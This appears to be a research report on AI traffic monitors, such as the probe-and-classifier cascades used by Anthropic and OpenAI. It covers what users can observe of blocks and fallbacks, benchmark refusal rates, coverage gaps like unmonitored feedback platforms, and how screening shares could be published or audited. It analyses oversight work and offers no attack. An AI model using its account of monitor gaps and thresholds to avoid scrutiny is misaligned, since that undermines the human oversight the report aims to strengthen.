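| Anthropic | Weapons monitor on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | December 2025 | Scores every exchange, escalates some and contributes to the final score | Measured: 5.5% escalated, 0.05% flagged by the whole system |
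| Anthropic | Six cyber probes on Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Flags misuse during the response | None known |
| Anthropic | Cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Screens traffic, escalates and contributes to the decision | Design: "all traffic"; no escalation rate known |
| Anthropic | Fable 5's safeguard on frontier model development, original version | 9 June 2026 | Unknown; steering vectors were one planned way to change responses | Estimate: about 0.03% of traffic affected |
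| Anthropic | Fable 5's safeguard on frontier model development, revised version | 11 June 2026 | Unknown; a classifier triggers a visible fallback | None known |
| Anthropic | Cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Same as for Fable 5's cyber safeguards | Design: "all traffic"; no escalation rate known |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | Not confirmed | None known |
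| Google | Misuse probes in Gemini | 2026 | Monitors misuse; unclear whether it can block alone | None known for live traffic |
| OpenAI | Two-tier biology monitor | Before GPT-5.6 | No probe; a topic classifier escalates to a costlier model | None known |
| OpenAI | Activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | July 2026 | Can interrupt a response; NeuralTrust says a separate check then decides | None known; a tenfold rise in blocked activity is a ratio for all of Sol's cyber safeguards |
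| OpenAI | Cyber safeguards on GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Builds on the GPT-5.6 safeguards | None known |
| Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Mistral | No probe-based monitor known | – | Unknown | None known |

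## What users and researchers can observe from outside

Users can see when a monitor stops a response or when another model answers in place of the one they chose. They rarely see when a monitor has checked and cleared a request. An outsider can therefore count blocks, but can't use that count to tell how much traffic the probes screen or escalate.

### What reaches the user

Other companies' software sends requests to Claude through an interface called the API. A classifier can block a request before the response starts or partway through. The server then returns a normal response with a field marked "refusal", not an error. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the policy areas that can appear in the reply, such as cyber misuse, biology or attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Customers who track only error rates will miss these refusals, so Anthropic advises counting them separately.

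Claude can also decline in its own words. These refusals arrive as ordinary text, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Outsiders can therefore distinguish a monitor's blocks from refusals the model writes, which helps them compare monitors with preference training. The comparison understates the effect of training because a block can hide a refusal the model would have written anyway. For example, if a monitor blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests and the model declines 30 of the other 40, a customer would count twice as many blocks as refusals written by the model, even if the model would have declined 90 of the 100 without a monitor.

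When a fallback model answers a flagged request in Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice and a label naming that model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. Counting the fallback model's answers can overstate how often the monitors acted, because after a block the API can send later requests in the conversation straight to that model for about an hour. If a monitor blocks the third of ten requests, the fallback model may answer eight of them.

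OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error code, "cyber_policy", that can appear even after a response has begun. For customers whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, a single suspicious request can produce this error. Other customers may see nothing until their activity passes a threshold and OpenAI temporarily withdraws their access. OpenAI expects these safeguards to affect only a small portion of traffic, but gives no percentage.

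Users can't see some interventions, at least at first. When OpenAI rerouted some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to an older model, only a test version of its command-line tool initially showed a notice, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that altered some answers without any notice to the user. According to WinBuzzer (2026), researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations. The number of visible interventions can therefore rise because a company discloses more of them, even if its monitors act just as often as before.

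### Notices for checks that clear

Anthropic's documentation doesn't describe any sign that a user would see if the probe escalated an exchange and the classifier then cleared it. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex users may see a message that a request needs additional safety checks, even if the check then clears and the response continues. If the check doesn't clear, the user sees "This content can't be shown".

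These checks apply to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra but not to Luna, which matches OpenAI's description of where it runs activation classifiers. According to NeuralTrust's summary of the system card, a response pauses when an activation classifier detects harmful content. Some of the notices may therefore appear because a probe escalated the exchange.

Counting the notices wouldn't give the probes' escalation share, because the notices don't identify the kind of monitor. An account's recent history can also trigger the checks. OpenAI may then temporarily check every request the account sends to Sol or Terra, including requests that no monitor would have escalated for their content. A later version of the page, OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, no longer explains these triggers.

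API customers may notice only a delay, because OpenAI can hold back a response while it runs more checks. Responses can also be slow for many unrelated reasons.

### Refusals on Frontier-Bench

Some of the most detailed public counts of blocks come from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks for measuring a model's abilities. In the Opus 5 system card, Anthropic reports results on Frontier-Bench, a set of 74 difficult tasks done on the command line. Opus 5 attempted each task five times, for a total of 370 trials. Its classifiers refused 5% of API calls, and the refusals were spread over 4% of trials. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of calls, in 26% of trials. For both models, Opus 4.8 took over when a classifier refused a call.

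It isn't clear whether the percentages are of all calls or only of calls in the affected trials. If Fable 5's classifiers flagged 42% of all calls, and all of those calls were in 26% of trials, then the affected trials had at least twice as many calls as the others on average. That is possible, because a model working through a long task usually receives the earlier conversation again with every call, so one flagged passage could cause many blocks. If the 42% covers only calls in the affected trials, and trials were of equal length, the overall share would be about 11% for Fable 5 and 0.2%, rather than 5%, for Opus 5.

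A few tasks could also account for most of the result. Opus 5's rate of 4% is about 15 of 370 trials, and three tasks would produce all 15 if the classifiers intervened in all five attempts at each.

Frontier-Bench emphasizes science and engineering, including computational biology, and Fable 5's broad restrictions on biology were still in force when Anthropic published these counts in July. A high rate on this benchmark is therefore unsurprising, and it is weak evidence of the rate for users who mostly want help with emails or ordinary software.

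Other evaluators found very different refusal rates for the same model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, gives several. A minimum rate can also be calculated from the testing company Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure. The difference comes from questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 refused at least 37% of the set. On Vals AI's overall index, the same change in scoring lowered the result by only 0.22 percentage points.

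| Requests to Fable 5 | Unit | Share refused or sent to another model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use, Anthropic's early data | Sessions | Under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Tasks | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Questions | 9% |
| Frontier-Bench | Trials | 26% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond | Questions | At least 37% |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Questions | Nearly 100% |

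Part of the variation comes from the units, since a long task gives the monitors more chances to intervene than a single question. The choice of subjects also has a large effect:

block rate = sum over all subjects of (share of requests on the subject × share of those requests blocked)

Suppose a monitor blocks 60% of biology requests and 0.1% of everything else. On a benchmark in which 40% of tasks involve biology, it would block about 24% of requests. On traffic with 1% biology, it would block about 0.7%. To convert one rate into the other, a researcher would need to know the mix of subjects in a company's traffic and the block rate for each subject.

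Comparing two models on the same benchmark avoids some of this problem. The share of affected trials was 85% lower for Opus 5 than for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* also predicted that Opus 5's cyber classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The match may be a coincidence, because the benchmark count isn't limited to cyber classifiers.

The fall from 42% to 5% of calls probably means that fewer harmless requests were blocked, as the commentator thezvi concludes in *Claude Opus 5*, but it doesn't mean the classifiers had become more accurate. Narrower rules could explain the whole drop. Opus 5 doesn't have Fable 5's biology restrictions, and it allows users to search source code for vulnerabilities, a change thezvi also mentions. Anthropic has since given Opus 5.5 biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's, so Opus 5's low rate may not apply to its successor.

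Anthropic also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Frontier-Bench and reports that the model never triggered a safety classifier. As an outside customer, Anthropic could tell only that OpenAI hadn't visibly intervened. OpenAI's monitors may still have screened every call and escalated some of them.

### Two systems with identical results

Anthropic's cascade can flag only exchanges that the probe has escalated, so the escalation rate can't be lower than the flag rate. If an outsider somehow learned that the system on Sonnet 4.5 flagged 0.05% of exchanges, they could conclude only that the probe escalated between 0.05% and 100% of all exchanges. The reported escalation rate was 5.5%.

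Users and researchers can't tell from a blocked reply which monitor was responsible. Anthropic documents a field for the policy area, but none for the monitor that flagged the exchange or its score. The timing of a block doesn't reliably identify the monitor, because text classifiers, like probes, can stop a response partway through, as Anthropic's original output classifier did.

Even a perfect record of what users receive would not be enough to determine how much traffic each method screens. For example, two hypothetical systems could handle the same million exchanges and use the same external classifier as their second stage. This classifier alone makes the final decision, and it would block 500 of the exchanges if it read them all.

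The first system starts with a probe, which escalates 55,000 exchanges. The second starts with a small text model, which escalates 100,000. Each set includes all 500 exchanges that the classifier would block. Both systems hold each response for the same fixed time, long enough to finish any check, and use the same wording when they block one.

| Per million exchanges | Probe first | Small text model first |
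|---|---|---|
| Exchanges screened by a probe | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Exchanges escalated | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Probe's share of escalations | 100% | 0% |
| Exchanges cleared after escalation | 54,500 | 99,500 |
| Exchanges blocked | 500 | 500 |

Every user gets the same response at the same moment from either system, so nobody could tell the two apart by analyzing the responses, even though the probe's share of escalations is 100% in one and 0% in the other. A third system could drop the first stage and have the classifier read everything. Users would again see the same results, but the share would be undefined because there would be no escalations.

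Real systems would differ more than this, because probes and text classifiers make different mistakes. Anthropic's probe flagged more benign scientific requests than its text classifiers did, so a pattern of wrongful blocks might be a clue to which kind of monitor is in use. But a text classifier with a looser threshold or different training data could produce the same pattern.

### What experiments on open models can add

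Researchers can observe every stage of a cascade if they build one themselves. They can download an open-weight model, read its activations, and train a probe and a text classifier on the same labelled examples. They can then set each monitor's threshold to catch, say, 95% of known violations and run both on a public collection of conversations such as WildChat. The share of conversations that score above a monitor's threshold is its escalation rate on that collection.

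Such an experiment can also measure how often the two monitors select the same conversations and how many labelled violations each would miss alone. Anthropic hasn't published either figure for its live traffic.

The resulting escalation rate could be precise but still far from any company's rate. If the probe escalated 5.5% of 100,000 randomly chosen conversations, the margin of sampling error would be only about 0.14 percentage points. The threshold matters far more. Anthropic's probe escalated about 1% of exchanges in one offline test and 5.5% of live traffic, so researchers who copied the design but guessed the threshold could easily be wrong by a factor of five.

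The model and the conversations would also differ from the company's. Each probe fits only one model, so an open model's probe might escalate different conversations than Claude's or Gemini's would. People in a public chat collection may ask for different things than a company's customers. Public chats are a poor substitute for long coding tasks in which the model reads files and uses tools.

These experiments are better suited to checking whether a company's claim is plausible. Suppose a company said that its probe escalated 0.01% of traffic and still caught nearly every violation, while the best open probes had to escalate at least 2% to do the same. Researchers would have good reason to ask how the company measured its figures, but they couldn't conclude that the claim was false, since the company might have better training data or traffic that is easier to classify.

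## How the figure could be published or audited

No AI law or code appears to require a developer to publish the share of traffic that its probes screen or escalate. A developer could add the figure to several kinds of report it already publishes, and some regulators and auditors could ask for it privately.

| Channel | Does it require a traffic share? | Who would see the figure |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | No, the developer chooses the contents | The public |
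| Anthropic's risk reports | No, but Anthropic must describe its safeguards and discuss how well they work | The public, unless Anthropic redacts it |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | No, but signatories must describe their safeguards | The European Commission, and perhaps the public in summary |
| Information requests under the EU's AI Act | Only if the Commission asks | The Commission |
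| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No, but large developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports | The public and state officials |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, but from 2028 an auditor must check the developer's compliance | The auditor, and the public if the developer includes it |
| Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI | Unknown | The evaluators |

### System cards and risk reports

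A system card usually comes out on the same day as the model, before there is a month of customer traffic to count. The previous model's figures would be a poor substitute, because each model needs its own probe. A developer could add the count later, since Anthropic and OpenAI both revise their cards after release.

Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months and cover all its public models, are a better place for the figure. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must describe the safeguards on each model and discuss their effectiveness, though it doesn't have to give numbers. It also promises to keep its practices in line with these descriptions or report any noteworthy departure. If Anthropic stated in a risk report that a probe screened 99.9% of customer requests, it would probably have to explain a later fall to 90%. Readers couldn't detect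 that fall from a report that stated only that classifiers monitor traffic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives exemptions from the company's weapons classifiers as numbers of people rather than amounts of traffic. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users were also exempt. Anthropic was also willing to serve any number of authorised US government users on classified networks without requiring the classifiers.

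These headcounts can't be converted into a share of traffic. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day. If 10,000 exempt people send 20 requests each, they account for 0.2% of the total. If they run automated research software that sends 1,000 requests each, they account for 10%.

Anthropic has been more specific about monitoring its own staff's use of Claude. In its August report, quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company gives sampling rates for this traffic and discloses that the monitoring omits some non-coding use and that part of its coverage is inconsistent. No similar breakdown is known for customer traffic.

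Figures like these are much more useful than general descriptions. For example, in its August post on security, Anthropic said it had expanded monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use in which its frontier models act as agents, which could mean 51% or 99% of them.

When Anthropic wrote the February report, it hadn't considered the risk from its human feedback platforms, where its biological-weapons classifiers were not running. According to The Next Web, it has since raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". It also says the discovery makes it more likely that other similar gaps exist.

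At the time, Anthropic already checked coverage by regularly sending identical test prompts to Claude on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, to confirm that the classifiers blocked the same content on each. But this kind of test can find gaps only on the platforms it includes. To find a forgotten platform, Anthropic would have to look through every request its models had served for those without a score.

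Outside reviewers could check such a count, but Anthropic's policy requires it to commission a review only if a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that threshold "a very high bar". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also request a review, but it didn't for the August report.

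An outside reviewer could check the exact escalation rate privately and publish a judgment on whether it supports the company's claims. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the February report in a similar way. It saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark which of its conclusions depended on nonpublic evidence.

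### Laws and official requests

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code of Practice (2025), which sets out one way to meet these duties. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model, including its safeguards. They publish a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

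Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can also request any information it needs to assess compliance. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse or give misleading answers. The Commission could therefore ask how many requests a company's probes scored last month. It isn't known to have done so, and confidentiality rules would probably keep the answer from the public.

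The California, New York and Illinois laws are similar. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), they require covered developers to publish transparency reports and frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, and to send state officials risk assessments and reports of critical safety incidents. Because the laws focus on catastrophic risks, they are more relevant to a probe for biological weapons than to one for ordinary fraud.

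California's SB 53 also bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they implement their frameworks. If a company's framework claimed that a probe screens all traffic, the state could take action over a serious gap in that coverage. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which might protect a company that didn't know about the gap. This rule makes a published number more credible, but gives a cautious company a reason not to publish one.

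Under Illinois's SB 315, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that California and New York don't require independent audits.

What the auditor can check depends heavily on what the developer has promised. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit covers compliance with the law's framework requirements. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that a framework must describe how the developer ensures the framework is carried out. If a framework commits the developer to screening at least 99% of requests with a probe, the auditor could ask for logs and calculate the share. But a framework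 that promises only "appropriate monitoring" gives the auditor no number to test.

Other provisions would make a published share more useful. Developers must give certain summaries in a machine-readable format, so researchers could easily compare figures from year to year. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so it couldn't drop a promise to screen 99% of requests without disclosing it.

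Members of Congress can also ask for figures, although a letter doesn't compel an answer. After Anthropic said that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs for security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar asked in a follow-up letter which period, models and types of evaluation that number covered. Anyone given a figure for the share of traffic screened would need to ask almost the same questions.

The newest channel, third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies, could give outsiders the closest view of how traffic is screened. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding such evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. The evaluators could compare monitoring logs with records of all requests served, but neither pledge is known to guarantee access to those logs or the right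 to publish findings from them.

### What social media companies already report

Meta has long published a "proactive rate" for content that breaks its rules on Facebook and Instagram:

proactive rate = content acted on that Meta found before a user reported it ÷ all content acted on

The rate for hate speech on Facebook rose from about 24% in late 2017 to about 95% in 2020. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2021 that Facebook employees had estimated the company's automated systems were removing posts responsible for only 3% to 5% of views of hate speech. Many readers could have mistaken the 95% for the share of all hate speech that Facebook was catching.

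Both figures can be right. Suppose users publish 100,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 4,000, having found 3,800 of them itself. The proactive rate is 95%, although 96% of the hateful posts are still up. The denominator leaves out everything Facebook missed. A probe's escalation share has the same weakness, because its denominator leaves out violations that no monitor escalated.

The proactive rate can also rise without any improvement in detection. If Meta finds 80,000 posts itself and another 20,000 through user reports, the rate is 80%. If users become discouraged and their reports lead to only 5,000, the rate rises to 94%.

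Meta responded to the Journal's article by pointing to prevalence, its estimate of how often people see violating content. Reviewers measure it by labelling a random sample of content views, including views of content that no system has flagged. By mid-2021, Meta put the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook at about five views in 10,000. AI developers could do something similar by labelling a random sample of the exchanges that their probes clear. However, prevalence doesn't show which safeguard caused a change, and it can fall because people post less hate speech.

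Meta also hired the accounting firm EY to audit its enforcement figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had calculated them fairly by its own stated criteria. An audit like this can catch counting errors, but even an audited proactive rate doesn't measure how much hate speech Facebook catches.

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services to describe their automated moderation and give indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. When an online platform removes content, it must also tell the user whether automated means detected the content and whether they were used in the decision. This distinction would be useful for a cascade, in which one monitor may find an exchange and another may determine the outcome. But probes and text classifiers both count as automated means under the Act, so its categories wouldn't show how much of the screening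 probes do.

Standard forms don't guarantee consistent data either. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed 353 million moderation records that eight large social media platforms submitted to the Act's public database in its first 100 days. They compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, most of all for X.

Anthropic already reports under the EU Digital Services Act because parts of Claude.ai fall within the Act's scope. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and notes that the required format is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai. The report describes the company's detection systems as Claude models that it has prompted or fine-tuned. That description doesn't fit a probe, although Anthropic was testing one on live traffic in December 2025.

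Anthropic also publishes one breakdown by detection method. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) says it sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Matching uploaded files against known material accounted for 12,614 of them, or 84%, and a machine-learning classifier for new material accounted for 2,018, or 13%. Another 193 concerned other kinds of exploitation. These categories do not account for the remaining 254 reports.

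The 84% may reflect how much of the uploaded material was already known, because matching can find only material that is already in a database. It therefore doesn't show that matching is the better method. The breakdown also doesn't show how many files both methods could have found, or how many they both missed. Interpreting a probe's share of escalations would require the same missing information.

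The hub's figures for banned accounts show why error rates matter. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the same six months, received about 398,000 appeals and reversed about 42,000 bans. The reversals are 0.4% of all bans but 10.6% of appeals. If the other bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake. People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal, so the true number is likely lower, but the published figures aren't enough to estimate how much lower.

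The change over time is also hard to interpret. In the previous six months, Anthropic had banned 1.45 million accounts, so bans rose almost eightfold. The increase could come from more users, more abuse, better detection or a campaign against automatically created accounts. The hub doesn't give the number of active accounts, so readers can't even adjust for growth.

### Reasons to publish and reasons to withhold

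Publishing the figure would be most useful for tracking one company over time. If a probe's escalation rate rose from 5.5% to 12% after an update, outsiders could ask whether the probe had become less accurate, the company had lowered the threshold for escalation, or customers had started making different requests. Regular publication would also help hold a company to its claims. Anthropic's staff might have noticed the gap on the feedback platforms much sooner if they had had to account for every unscreened request in a quarterly figure.

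Comparing companies is harder, because an honest company can look worse than a less careful one. If two companies screen the same traffic, the one that counts unscreened contractor chats in its denominator would report a lower screened share than the one that leaves them out.

Companies can reasonably keep some details private. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that its internal version contained proprietary information, preliminary analyses and details that could help attackers. Anthropic's current policy also allows redactions for legal and privacy reasons.

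Security is a stronger reason to withhold detailed figures than aggregate ones. A breakdown by narrow topic could show where monitoring is lightest, and weekly figures could help attackers see how a company responds to them. A single monthly percentage across all topics would reveal much less. Anthropic has already published an escalation rate and a flag rate for Sonnet 4.5, so it evidently considered both safe to release.

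Commercial secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold a percentage. Competitors could use the total number of requests to infer how fast a company is growing, but they can't work out that total from "5.5% of requests". An escalation rate might help a competitor estimate the cost of monitoring, but Anthropic has already published such an estimate.

A harder problem is that people may try to improve the number instead of the protection. For example, a company can lower its escalation rate by raising the probe's threshold, but the probe then misses more misuse. If investors or regulators treated a high probe share as a sign of safety, companies might even remove text classifiers that catch things their probes don't.

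Companies can reduce the security risk by publishing a range, such as 1% to 10%, or by waiting six months to publish. But the range would hide a rise from 2% to 9%, and after six months the company may have replaced the model. An old figure still helps researchers studying a trend over several years.

Under either compromise, a company would still be tempted to improve the number in ways that weaken protection. Publishing several related figures would help more, because a company that raised its threshold to lower the escalation rate would probably also catch fewer violations. An auditor could check for this by testing the system without warning and asking why thresholds had changed.

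Companies may also redact more than they need to. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to review a draft of the August risk report and published the results. One criticism was that Anthropic had removed an entire incident when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident out. A review by a company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent one, but the suggestion also applies to traffic figures, since a company that can't publish an exact rate may still be able to publish a range.

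### A minimum useful disclosure

A company would need to publish at least seven things for outsiders to interpret a probe's share of traffic. Anthropic's count for Sonnet 4.5 provides some of them.

| Item | What the company should publish | What Anthropic published for Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which monitors run, in what order, and which can block a request | A probe scores every exchange, a classifier reads those it escalates, and a blend of both scores decides |
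| Period | Start and end dates, plus any change to the model, monitors or thresholds | 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 |
| Denominator | The unit of counting and which traffic it includes | "Traffic" for escalations and queries for flags |
| Exemptions | The share of requests that the monitors don't score or can't block | None for that month |
| Escalation rate | The share of screened requests that the probe escalates | 5.5% |
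| Flag rate | The share of screened requests that the whole system flags | 0.05% |
| Ablation result | The share of confirmed violations the system would miss without each kind of monitor, at the same false-alarm rate | None for live traffic |

The denominator should start with every request the model served, including those from exempt customers and internal users (staff and contractors). The company can then subtract the requests from each group and publish that group's share of the total. For example, it might report that exempt customers sent 2% of requests, internal users sent 5%, and a probe scored 99.9% of the rest. The probe would then have screened about 92.9% of all requests, assuming it scored none from the excluded groups. Readers could use whichever figure suited their question.

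To verify the figure, an auditor should take the list of requests from the servers that run the model, not from the monitoring system. An auditor could not have found the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms from monitoring records, because logging was off too, but the raw transcripts still existed. If an auditor picked 3,000 requests at random from a complete list and found a probe score for every one, they could be 95% confident that the probe had missed no more than about 0.1% of requests.

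The company can calculate the escalation and flag rates automatically, but the ablation requires people to read conversations. It would also need a fairly large sample. With only 80 confirmed violations, a unique-catch share of 12.5% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 22%, so a change from 12.5% one quarter to 17% the next could easily be chance.

Narrowing the margin of error to about three percentage points would take around 470 confirmed violations. If 16% of flagged exchanges were real violations, reviewers would have to read about 2,900 of them. A large developer could manage that once or twice a year, although more people would be reading private conversations. The company could publish the other six items every quarter and update the ablation less often.
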